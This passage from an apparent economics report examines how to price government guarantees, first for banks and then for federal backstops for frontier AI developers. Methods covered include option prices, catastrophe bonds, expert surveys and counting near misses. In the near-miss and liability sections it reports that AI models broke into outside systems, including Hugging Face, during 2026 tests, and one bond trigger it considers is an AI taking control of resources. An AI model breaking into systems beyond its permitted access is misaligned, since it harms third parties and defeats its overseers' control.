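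The rise in banks' borrowing costs reflects both weaker faith in rescues and how banks respond to it. A bank that loses cheap guaranteed funding borrows less, which changes its chance of default and what creditors would recover. Falasconi therefore adds a model of this response. In that model, the perceived chance of a rescue was about 94 percent before 2008, fell to 75 percent by 2010, and later recovered to about 85 percent. The decline accounts for 28 of the 34 basis points by which borrowing costs rose.

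*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) also finds that rescue expectations fell. For a given risk of insolvency, the largest US banks paid roughly 170 percent more to borrow in wholesale markets after the crisis than before it. The two studies agree on the direction, but the exact probabilities are less certain. Falasconi assumes that rescues help creditors but not shareholders. If investors expected a rescue to help shareholders too, put options would also understate the chance of default.

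*Market Pricing of Deposit Insurance* (Duffie, Jarrow and colleagues, 2008) proposes estimating market-implied default rates from the prices of banks' other debt, combined with statistical models of bank failure. This avoids inferring the value of a bank's assets, but it requires traded debt whose holders expect to lose money in a failure, and enough past failures to fit the statistical model. Pennacchi, in *Deposit Insurance*, also favors relying more on market information to set fair premiums. That seems sound for banks that investors expect the government to let fail. For the largest banks, premiums based on market prices could be too low, because investors who expect a taxpayer rescue accept lower yields on those banks' debt.

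### Insured firms change their behavior

A measure of risk that is accurate before the guarantee can be wrong afterward. In the example with $150 of assets and no jumps, if cheap guaranteed borrowing leads the owners to raise asset volatility from 15 to 20 percent, the cost of the guarantee rises from 2 to 19 basis points.

*Foreseen Risks*, which builds on Merton's model of deposit insurance, finds that banks generally take more risk when their franchise value, the value of staying in business, is low, because they have less to lose by failing. Risk measured in profitable years can therefore understate the risk in bad years.

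Charging for the guarantee helps only if the price covers market risk as well as the expected loss. In her survey, Lucas cites a result by Pennacchi that premiums equal to the expected loss encourage banks to take too much market risk. Suppose two loans have the same expected loss, but one tends to default in recessions and so pays more interest. A bank that pays the same premium for either loan has a reason to choose the one with the higher interest.

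Analysts can also overestimate how well people use a guarantee. US student borrowers once had the right to convert floating-rate loans into fixed-rate ones, and Lucas describes a study that valued this right at 1.2 to 6.4 percent of the loan, depending on interest rates. Borrowers used the right more when it was worth more, but their timing was far from perfect. Basing the estimate on their actual behavior roughly halved the estimated cost.

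Valuations that ignore how a guarantee changes behavior can be corrected by modeling that response. *Pricing Deposit Insurance Premiums with Moral Hazard and Hedging with Credit Default Swaps* (2017) uses data on deposit rates and default swap prices. It treats the rates banks offer depositors as a sign of risk-taking, and includes early closure and forbearance in the same formula. The best evidence would come from comparing similar firms with and without a guarantee, or the same firms before and after they got one. Neither comparison is possible within an industry that has had a guarantee from the start.

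### Governments change the promise

Most valuations price the guarantee as the law describes it, but politicians often change it once losses occur. The US government protected deposits above the legal insurance limit in 2023, and Congress paid for pensions that PBGC had never insured. Congress can also withdraw protection, as it tried to do for large banks' creditors in 2010.

In *How Much Would It Cost to Guarantee Debt for All Publicly Traded US Corporations?*, Miller (2024) used Merton's method to value a one-year guarantee of listed companies' debts in every quarter from 1971 to 2022. He assumed that the government would cover all bank deposits, even those above the legal limit. The median cost was $6 billion and the average $30 billion, but the cost reached $983 billion in early 2009. Governments are most likely to extend cover in quarters like that one, so multiplying the average cost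 by the average chance of an extension would give far too low an estimate.

The usual fix is to model the government's behavior as an explicit rule. *Banking Policy and the Pricing of Deposit Guarantees* (1991), an International Monetary Fund paper, does this for the reorganization of failing banks. It also avoids the inconsistent assumptions that earlier option models made about what investors and the government know. Fitting such a rule requires a record of past decisions, including refusals to help, and there are few of these for the largest rescues.

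Where there is too little evidence to settle on one policy, an analyst can price the guarantee under each plausible policy and publish the probabilities used to combine the results. This approach would suit Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In *Reprivatizing Fannie and Freddie* (2025), Lucas expects government backing to continue if the companies return to private ownership, but says it could be explicit, implicit or a mixture. An estimate based only on the final legal text could miss much of the liability.

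### When a biased estimate beats zero

Defenders of these methods can accept all these faults and still object to a cash budget that records a new guarantee as free. Irwin warns in *Government Guarantees* (2007) that governments are tempted to grant too many guarantees because the costs are hard to estimate and usually missing from their accounts. Lucas argues in *Valuing the GSEs* that guarantees on highly indebted financial companies are complex to value, but that workable techniques exist. She adds that the usual alternative to market-based discount rates, the government's own borrowing rate, is also a market price and open to similar criticism.

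The defenders are right that an imperfect estimate is closer to the true cost than zero is, provided it falls between zero and twice that cost. Guaranteeing $100 billion of debt for the firm that might lose half its assets costs $270 million a year. The smooth model's estimate of about $30 million is poor, but it is closer than zero. An overestimate would be further off than zero only if it exceeded $540 million.

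However, a more accurate estimate does not always lead to a better decision. If the guarantee's public benefits are worth $100 million a year, a legislature would wrongly approve it at an estimated cost of either zero or $30 million, because the true cost is $270 million. A more accurate estimate can even make the choice between guarantees worse. Suppose a second guarantee covers a firm with no jump risk and truly costs $50 million. Under the smooth model, the $270 million guarantee would appear cheaper, while a cash budget would show no difference between them.

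A low estimate can also give false comfort. Readers who understand a cash budget know that it leaves out the cost of guarantees, but they could take the $2 million estimate for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which came from well-known economists, as evidence that the risk was negligible.

The defenders' argument is strongest when the errors are similar across the programs being compared, as they probably are for many federal loans with long default records. It also holds when the decision would be the same at any plausible cost. CBO's rough figure for the nuclear liability cap is an example. The argument is weakest when most of the cost comes from a rare, large loss that the model leaves out.

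## What market prices can say about a guarantee for frontier AI developers

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have the US government pay for the worst harm caused by frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Nearly all the cost of such a guarantee would come from rare, very large losses. Some developers now have traded shares, so market prices may help estimate that cost.

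### What the proposals would cover

Most of the proposals divide cover into layers, with the government covering the largest losses. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) describes three tiers: developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. Stetler argues that federal reinsurance has kept markets working in nuclear energy, farming, health care and finance despite volatile losses. The abstract does not give the dollar amount at which the federal tier would begin or what the government would charge for it.

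Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think private insurers could absorb, with some strain, AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger ones, they suggest a developer-owned mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and several insurers, and Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance.

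*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, recommends that Congress prepare a backstop now but wait for better loss data before activating it. The backstop is meant for a failure in one widely used AI model that causes losses at thousands of companies at once. Losses would be covered in three layers, a structure taken from Trout and colleagues: private parties would bear roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would pay up to the low tens of billions, and federal money would cover losses beyond that.

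Both reports cite the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law, and describe the government as its top layer. So does *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article which proposes a similar system for AI. For large reactors, however, the Act no longer commits federal money above the liability cap. An explicit federal layer for AI would therefore be a bigger commitment than the government now makes under the Act.

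CSIS proposes no premium for the federal backstop. It says that if private AI insurance develops well, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. A cash budget would also record no cost until a payout, but a 1 percent chance each year of a $100 billion payout is an expected loss of $1 billion a year.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to ask insurers each year what a hypothetical AI catastrophe would cost, as the Treasury already does for terrorism. They do not go as far as proposing a guarantee.

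### How far insurers have withdrawn

The simplest way to price a guarantee would be to use the premium private insurers charge for the same losses, but insurers are moving to exclude AI losses. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to exclude them from business policies, and by April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. The Geneva Association, an insurance research group, matched 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate policy in a table. Of the 112 combinations, insurers exclude 90, offer limited cover for nine and full cover for 13.

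An insurer with approval to exclude AI losses might not do so. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to. Many older policies still cover AI losses because they don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) was in such policies as of March 2026. The insurers had not charged for that risk, so the premiums on these policies contain no information about it.

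Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI. The developers have a different problem, because no insurer will sell them enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case and is paying it from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent. But a captive's premium is a transfer within the company, so it is not a market price.

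Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market should grow as one did for cyberattacks. There are early signs of such a market, but its policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right, premiums for those policies would provide little information about losses a thousand times larger. Economists had the same problem when they tried to price the nuclear liability cap from the premium on a small first layer of coverage.

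### Lenders or victims

A government could promise to repay a developer's lenders if the developer defaults, or it could promise to pay people and businesses that the developer's systems harm. People often call both a backstop for AI, but their prices are very different.

Merton's model can price a guarantee of a developer's debt. Suppose a developer has assets worth $500 billion, owes $50 billion, and has an asset volatility of 60 percent. Guaranteeing the debt for a year would then be worth about $1.3 million, or a quarter of a basis point of the debt. The price is low because the assets have to lose 90 percent of their value before the lenders lose anything. A 1 percent annual chance that the assets suddenly became worthless would raise the price to at least $500 million a year. The guarantee could never pay more than the developer owes.

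The second promise has no such limit, and different events trigger it. A developer that had hurt nobody could default because customers stopped paying for its products. Trout and colleagues worry about this too, because technology companies are spending about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure and a loss of confidence could make credit scarce. A developer could also do enormous damage and still pay its lenders on time. The two promises overlap only if courts hold a developer liable for more than it can pay, because its victims then become creditors as well.

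The proposals from Stetler, Trout and CSIS all concern the second promise. Share prices are useful for that promise only to the extent that harm to other people becomes a loss to shareholders.

### Which developers investors can trade

The table covers five leading US developers as of early December 2026.

| Developer | What investors can trade | What else affects the price |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shares since November 19, 2026; options since November 23 | Little besides AI |
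| OpenAI | No listed shares yet | – |
| Google DeepMind | Shares, options and bonds of its parent, Alphabet | Search advertising, YouTube, cloud computing |
| Meta | Its own shares, options and bonds | Advertising on social networks |
| xAI | Shares of its parent, SpaceX, since June 2026 | Rockets and satellite internet |

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, selling shares at $83 each (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It started trading at a value of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), and several US exchanges introduced options on the shares two trading days later (Bulusu, *US venues to roll out Anthropic options*, 2026). On November 24, the shares fell to about $76, 34 percent below their peak of the previous week. Inquisitr's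 *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear reason for the fall. By noon that day, investors had traded almost 500,000 options contracts.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). It has since moved the offering to the first half of 2027. In the meantime, it is trying to raise up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. These valuations come from occasional negotiations, so they are a poor basis for estimating volatility.

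When AI is one division of a larger company, its risk is hard to see in the share price. Suppose a parent company whose main business is advertising is worth $4 trillion, including $400 billion for its AI division. If news about AI safety cut the division's value by a quarter, the parent's shares would fall by 2.5 percent, a drop that bad advertising news might also cause. The parent's volatility would mostly reflect the advertising business. An analyst would need a separate estimate of the AI division's value and risk, which no traded price provides.

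A large parent's share price can reflect larger damages than a smaller developer's can, provided victims can make claims on the parent's other businesses. If the parent is worth $4 trillion, a $600 billion bill would cost shareholders 15 percent of their money and a $2 trillion bill would cost them half, whereas either would bankrupt a smaller developer. But if the AI division is a separate company and the courts respect that separation, shareholders can lose no more than the division is worth.

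### Harm beyond what shareholders can lose

Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, which limits what we can learn from a share price. The table shows who would bear the cost of three possible disasters if a developer worth $500 billion, with no debt, were liable for all the harm it caused. The last two rows assume a guarantee like the one CSIS describes, starting at $25 billion, and a law that caps the developer's liability at the same amount.

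| | $300 billion of harm | $600 billion of harm | $2 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders lose, with no guarantee | $300 billion | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Guarantee of everything above $500 billion pays | $0 | $100 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Guarantee of everything above $25 billion pays | $275 billion | $575 billion | $1.975 trillion |
| Part of that payment that spares shareholders | $275 billion | $475 billion | $475 billion |

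The second and third disasters wipe out the shareholders equally. If investors believed that one of them had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, they would pay the same for the shares whichever one it was. Yet if that 1 percent is a risk-neutral probability, a guarantee of all losses above $500 billion would be worth $1 billion a year in one case and $15 billion in the other. Every put on the shares would also pay the same in both cases, so an analyst could not tell from share or option prices which figure was right.

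Anthropic's higher value raises the limit but does not remove it. Trout and colleagues cite experts who fear that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, and they put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion. Damage on that scale would be several times Anthropic's market value.

Bond prices would be slightly more informative. Suppose the developer also had $50 billion of unsecured bonds, and that bondholders and victims shared its $500 billion in proportion to their claims. Bondholders would recover 77 cents on the dollar after $600 billion of harm, but 24 cents after $2 trillion. With a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster, they would demand an extra yield of about 23 basis points in the first case and 76 in the second. But bond prices also become less informative as the harm grows. If the harm were $20 trillion instead of $2 trillion,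 the extra yield would rise by only another 22 basis points, because bondholders can't lose more than they invested. An extra yield of 76 basis points could also equally reflect a 3.3 percent yearly chance of the $600 billion disaster or a 1 percent chance of the $2 trillion one.

Option prices could put an upper limit on the chance that a developer is ruined. Suppose a one-year put on its shares with a strike price of $10 cost 10 cents. The put would pay $10 if the shares became worthless, so the risk-neutral chance of that happening within the year, from any cause, could be at most about 1 percent. Without such an option, an analyst has to infer the risk from the share price, where it is almost impossible to detect. A steady 1 percent yearly chance of ruin lowers a share's value about as much as cutting forecast profit growth by one percentage point, and investors in a young AI company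 disagree about growth by far more than that.

Even this limit applies only to harm that the developer has to pay for, which may be a small part of the total. OpenAI's standard contract caps what a business customer can recover at the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. A customer that paid $1 million and lost $50 million would normally have to bear the other $49 million. People outside the contract can still sue, but they have to prove that the developer was at fault, and the law on this is unsettled. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face asked for $100 million of computing power for community defenses, and according to CSIS, OpenAI has not agreed.

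The example also assumes that a developer worth $500 billion could pay $500 billion. Much of its value is expected profit, which might disappear after a disaster. If the developer could raise only $50 billion, a guarantee of whatever it couldn't pay would cost $550 billion in the middle column, instead of the $100 billion an analyst would get by using market value as the attachment point.

Limited liability affects safety as well as valuation. In an essay on nuclear insurance and AI, Reddy writes that once a company's liability exceeds what it can pay, spending more on safety does not lower its expected cost. This is true of spending that would reduce the harm from $2 trillion to $600 billion, since shareholders in a $500 billion company lose everything either way, but spending that makes the disaster less likely still protects their $500 billion.

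### A basket-index spread for AI companies

Kelly and colleagues compared the price of puts on individual banks with the price of a put on the whole sector during the 2008 crisis, and found signs in the gap that investors expected a rescue. Repeating this for AI would require options on each developer and on an index made up mainly of developers. Anthropic is the only one of the five whose options mostly reflect AI, and they have traded for two weeks. If it were the only company in the index, the gap would always be zero, because a put on the index would be the same as a put on Anthropic. If OpenAI lists in 2027, there will be two companies to include. Technology funds are no substitute, because most of their value is in companies that the guarantee would not cover.

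If six developers are listed in a few years, with an actively traded index, the spread could show whether investors expect the government to rescue the developers' shareholders from an industry-wide collapse. But a guarantee that pays victims for harm above $500 billion would not change the price of any option on the shares of the developer in the example, because its shareholders get nothing whether or not the government pays the victims.

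A guarantee with a low attachment point would raise the developer's share price if the law also capped the developer's liability at that point. In the table, such a guarantee saves shareholders $475 billion in either of the two largest disasters. If the chance of such a disaster is 1 percent a year, each year of cover is worth $4.75 billion, or about 1 percent of the developer's value. If Congress unexpectedly passed such a law for many years at once, the jump in the share price might be large enough to measure. The jump from a single year of cover would be too small to distinguish from ordinary movements, since Anthropic's shares fell 13 percent in a day for no obvious reason. In both cases, the jump would reflect the gift to shareholders but not the harm above $500 billion, which could be most of the cost to taxpayers.

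### Catastrophe bonds as a source of prices

If existing securities can't provide the price, a new one might. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the entity uses some or all of the money to pay claims, and investors lose that amount.

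Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money each year. They add four to six times that amount to compensate investors for a new and poorly understood risk, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. By their account, the extra payments on existing catastrophe bonds have been roughly two to five times the expected loss.

Reti and Weil estimate the size of the market from what developers might be willing to pay. They assume that five developers would each spend about $10 million a year on coupons, which together would support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators made the bonds compulsory or investors grew more confident. Even $5 billion is one three-hundredth of the $1.5 trillion payment in the example, so bonds on this scale would not replace a federal guarantee.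 The cover is also expensive because investors have to put up the full amount in advance. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber insurance market.

The price of a small bond could still be useful, and Reti and Weil point out that even a failed sale would be informative, because it would suggest that investors think the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. A failed sale might also mean that investors didn't understand the product, which Trout and colleagues consider a serious obstacle. Developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do, so someone would have to pay for a costly assessment before the sale. To address this, Reti and Weil propose an independent safety index, based on audits, that would set part of each developer's coupon. No such index exists yet, and the market's price would be only as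 reliable as the audits.

A coupon alone would not be enough to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Under Reti and Weil's formula, a 12 percent coupon could reflect an expected loss of 2 percent plus an added charge five times that size, or an expected loss of 4 percent plus a charge twice that size. This matters less for a fair-value estimate, which includes both the expected loss and the added charge. AI bonds may be better evidence of the charge for market risk than hurricane bonds, because Reti and Weil expect an AI catastrophe to lower the price of AI shares.

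The harder problem is defining the event. Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger.

| Bond pays when | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Matches actual liability | Victims and investors could wait years |
| A measurable event occurs, such as an AI system taking control of more than a set amount of resources | Fast | The event may occur without much harm, or the harm without the event |
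| AI losses across the whole industry pass a set level | No need to decide which developer was responsible | A careful developer pays for a careless one |

They suggest combining the first two, so that a measurable event would freeze the money and a court would later decide whether to release it. That would speed up the freezing but not the court's decision. The third trigger avoids disputes between developers, but somebody still has to decide which losses AI caused. If a criminal uses an AI model to plan an attack that also needed stolen passwords and a careless hospital, people may not agree on whether AI caused the loss. Insurers and the drug company Merck fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack, with about $1.4 billion at stake, and settled only in January 2024. CSIS cites that case as a warning for the federal backstop, which would need its own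 definition. A bond's price would depend on how its trigger is worded, so it is a good guide to the cost of a guarantee only if the guarantee uses the same wording.

Like the price of a share, the price of a single bond would not reflect the full size of the harm. A $500 million bond loses $500 million whether the harm is $20 billion or $2 trillion. Several small bonds with different triggers would provide more information. Suppose one bond pays if harm exceeds $500 billion and another if it exceeds $2 trillion, and their prices imply risk-neutral probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 percent a year. A guarantee of all harm between those two amounts would pay at most $1.5 trillion. It would have a 0.5 percent chance of paying something and at least a 0.1 percent chance of paying the full amount, so it must be worth between $1.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A third bond with a trigger in between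 would narrow the range. Harm above the highest trigger would remain unpriced, so this approach suits a guarantee with an upper limit, like the $100 billion cap on the federal terrorism program.

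## Pricing an AI guarantee without a market price or a loss record

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). A government that guaranteed such losses would have no premium to copy and no past claims to average. It would have to estimate the size of the loss and its yearly probability from written scenarios, experts' judgments and near misses.

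### Scenarios for the size of the loss

The size of a loss is easier to estimate than its probability, because an analyst can describe an event in detail and add up the damage. Insurers already do this every year for the Treasury's terrorism program, and Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want a similar exercise for AI. They cite a modeled attack on nuclear power plants with losses of more than $240 billion. The terrorism program spends only $4 million to $7 million a year.

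But the terrorism exercise mainly estimates what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for estimating both. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars, which 5,000 people ride before the system shuts down. A separate group of underwriters estimates the catastrophe's probability and the losses it would cause. An agency then publishes the results, and the writers start on the next story.

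To get the expected annual loss, the analyst multiplies each scenario's yearly probability by its loss and sums the results. Suppose underwriters put the yearly chance of a $300 billion cyberattack at 0.1 percent and that of a $50 billion one at 0.4 percent. Together the two scenarios add $500 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who used only past AI catastrophes would wrongly estimate zero, because there have been none. The scenario method still omits events that nobody has imagined. It can also count the same risk twice if two scenarios describe versions of one attack and the underwriters give each the full probability.

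This work takes money and specialist staff. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on frontier AI, argues that an insurer dedicated to a few developers would invest more in it than ordinary insurers do, because waiting to learn from claims would be too risky for it.

### Asking experts for the odds

Analysts mostly rely on experts to estimate the probability. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, then revise their own. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version in which each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence. The nuclear industry also uses expert judgment where it lacks data.

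Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent attempt for AI in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts in that area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The table gives the average probability of that level for four of the risks.

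| Risk | If nobody adds safeguards | 95% interval for that average | With cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |

If the risk is steady, 21.5 percent over five years is about 4.7 percent a year. The intervals show only how precisely the survey measured the average answer, and Saeri and colleagues report that individual experts disagreed sharply on the chance of catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, but for much worse events, such as 800 million deaths. Some of the remaining gap may come from who answered. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than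 forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

The survey's probabilities can't be used directly to price a guarantee. Many of the harms would never lead to a claim against a developer, and the 24 risks overlap. Experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85 percent, but if all 18 described the same event, it could be close to the highest probability given to any one of them. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability.

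*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates dollar losses from nine kinds of cyberattack. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. Because these factors are multiplied, the yearly loss would be about five times as large if AI raised each of them by half.

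Nine experts worked through one of these models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the disagreement over quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable. A minority of very high estimates largely determined the average estimated loss, which lay above the middle half of the distribution. When Murray and colleagues had an AI model simulate the experts instead, the estimated increase in risk was in some cases less than a tenth as large. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. There are many past cases of ransomware, so experts would probably disagree even more about a catastrophe.

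With so few experts, the method of combining their answers can matter as much as the answers. Suppose eight experts put the yearly chance of a $200 billion payout at 0.1 percent and the ninth puts it at 4 percent. The median is 0.1 percent, which gives an expected loss of $200 million. The average is 0.53 percent, which gives $1.1 billion, and the ninth expert's answer accounts for more than four-fifths of that.

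### Counting near misses

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so analysts can count them. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum note in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report from the cyber-risk modeling company CyberCube, that models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered real outside computer systems during tests in 2026. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN and The Indian Express. CSIS wants a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on US aviation's system for collecting safety reports.

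The analyst gets a yearly probability by multiplying the number of near misses in a year by the chance that any one of them becomes a catastrophe. If there are 20 near misses a year, a yearly probability of 0.1 percent means that one in 20,000 becomes a catastrophe, and 2 percent means one in 1,000. The analyst can't tell from the count alone which is right. By the same arithmetic as for any clean record, ruling out one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 near misses without a catastrophe, or 150 years at 20 a year.

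The count of near misses can also rise because developers run more tests or report more honestly, even if the danger has not changed. Near misses are more useful for learning how failures begin, which lets scenario writers start from real events.

Testing can supply some of the missing evidence. Trout and colleagues calculate an expected loss as severity times probability times usage. Testers can attack a system to find out how badly it can fail, and run it under normal conditions to find out how often it fails. An insurer could use such results to price coverage for a customer-service agent that might leak data. For a catastrophe, the analyst would still have to estimate how often the failures seen in tests would cause enormous damage in real use.

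### Why last year's data mislead

Even a good loss record would quickly become less useful if the risk were changing. If the chance of a claim doubled every year, an analyst who knew the exact chance for each of the past five years and averaged them would get only about a fifth of next year's chance.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, show how quickly AI models have improved at breaking into computer networks. In April 2026, a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which an earlier OpenAI model had never done. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access, so the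 results don't show how often real attacks would succeed. But an insurer that had based its assumptions on what models could do in April would have had to replace those assumptions within eight months.

The expert studies have aged too. Saeri and colleagues finished their survey in November 2025, and the best models available to Murray and colleagues date from that autumn. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by linking their estimates to test scores, so an analyst can update the risk when a stronger model appears. However, their experts disagreed most about stronger models.

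Cyber insurers have underestimated losses before. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry’s Glass Jaw?* reports that ransomware cost them $500 million in 2019 and eight to twelve times as much in 2025, and that prices rose sharply. It suggests that actuaries revisit their assumptions about how often attacks happen. Old data could also overstate the risk if defenses improve faster than attacks, so an analyst can't correct for the data's age just by adding a margin.

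### A price between $0.2 billion and $16 billion

Suppose a federal guarantee pays $200 billion if an AI catastrophe occurs and nothing otherwise. The table gives its yearly price in billions of dollars, ignoring interest. At a loss multiple of 1, the price equals the expected loss, and higher multiples add a charge for market risk.

| Yearly probability | Loss multiple of 1 | Loss multiple of 2 | Loss multiple of 4 |
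|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2% | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The highest price is 80 times the lowest. The probability accounts for a factor of 20 and the loss multiple for a factor of 4, so better evidence about the probability would narrow the range most. For comparison, CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* estimates a 10 percent chance that cyber insurers' claims will exceed their plans by 20 percent of premiums. If an insurer had planned for claims of 60 percent of premiums, its claims would then be a third higher than planned.

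The range could be even wider. At 4.7 percent a year, the highest figure from the expert survey, the expected loss alone would be about $9.5 billion. The multiple could also exceed four. CBO's estimates for commercial loans imply about 3.6, but the AI catastrophe bonds that Reti and Weil propose would pay investors five to seven times the expected loss. Part of that payment would be a charge for capital, which a government can largely avoid.

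### When developers fail together

The table treats the catastrophe as a single event, but a guarantee would cover several developers. Suppose there are four, each with a 0.5 percent yearly chance of causing a $50 billion loss. The losses could be independent, or one cause could trigger them all.

| | Independent losses | Simultaneous losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total loss per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
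| Chance of any loss | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a $200 billion loss | Under one in a billion | 0.5% |
| Expected cost of covering losses above $100 billion | About $25,000 | $500 million |

In both cases, the expected total is four times 0.5 percent of $50 billion. If the losses are independent, the chance that all four occur in one year is 0.005 to the fourth power.

The last row matters most for the current proposals, in which the government covers only the top layer. If losses are independent, the government pays nothing unless at least three developers fail in the same year. If they are simultaneous, the same guarantee costs 20,000 times as much. Even if only a tenth of each developer's 0.5 percent risk came from a common cause, the top layer would have an expected cost of about $50 million.

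Uncertainty about the probability also makes the developers' losses correlated. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that frontier AI is dangerous enough to give each of four developers a 5 percent yearly risk of loss, and otherwise the risk is zero. Each developer's average risk is still 0.5 percent, but losses at all four in one year are 1,000 times as likely as in the independent case, even if nothing connects the failures themselves. The chance of all four losses is still only about one in 1.6 million, so the price depends mainly on whether a single event could make all four fail.

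That could plausibly happen in several ways. Laux and colleagues note that thousands of organizations now rely on a handful of AI models, so one flaw or bad update can spread to many companies at once. They also expect AI-assisted programming to lead to the same code libraries being used almost everywhere, so one vulnerability could expose several developers and their customers. Analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter are less worried. CAS's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports their argument that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually concerns catastrophe modelers, though it will probably make cyber incidents more frequent and severe.

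The 2026 test incidents are evidence that AI models share weaknesses, since models from four competing companies behaved similarly. They are much weaker evidence for simultaneous catastrophes, because they involved separate tests, came to light over several months, and caused no losses near the scale of a federal guarantee. An analyst could reasonably use them to reject the assumption that the risks are fully independent, but they don't show how much of the risk is shared.

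### Contract terms that limit the cost of a wrong estimate

A government that can't estimate a risk well can still limit how much of it it guarantees. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to the Treasury from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, proposes federal reinsurance for cyberattacks that the private market struggles to cover. The government would pay only after industry-wide losses passed a set level, and its total liability would be capped. Insurers would bear a first layer of losses and a share of those above it, and the government would recoup its payments afterward.

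The next table applies three of these terms, one after another, to the $200 billion guarantee.

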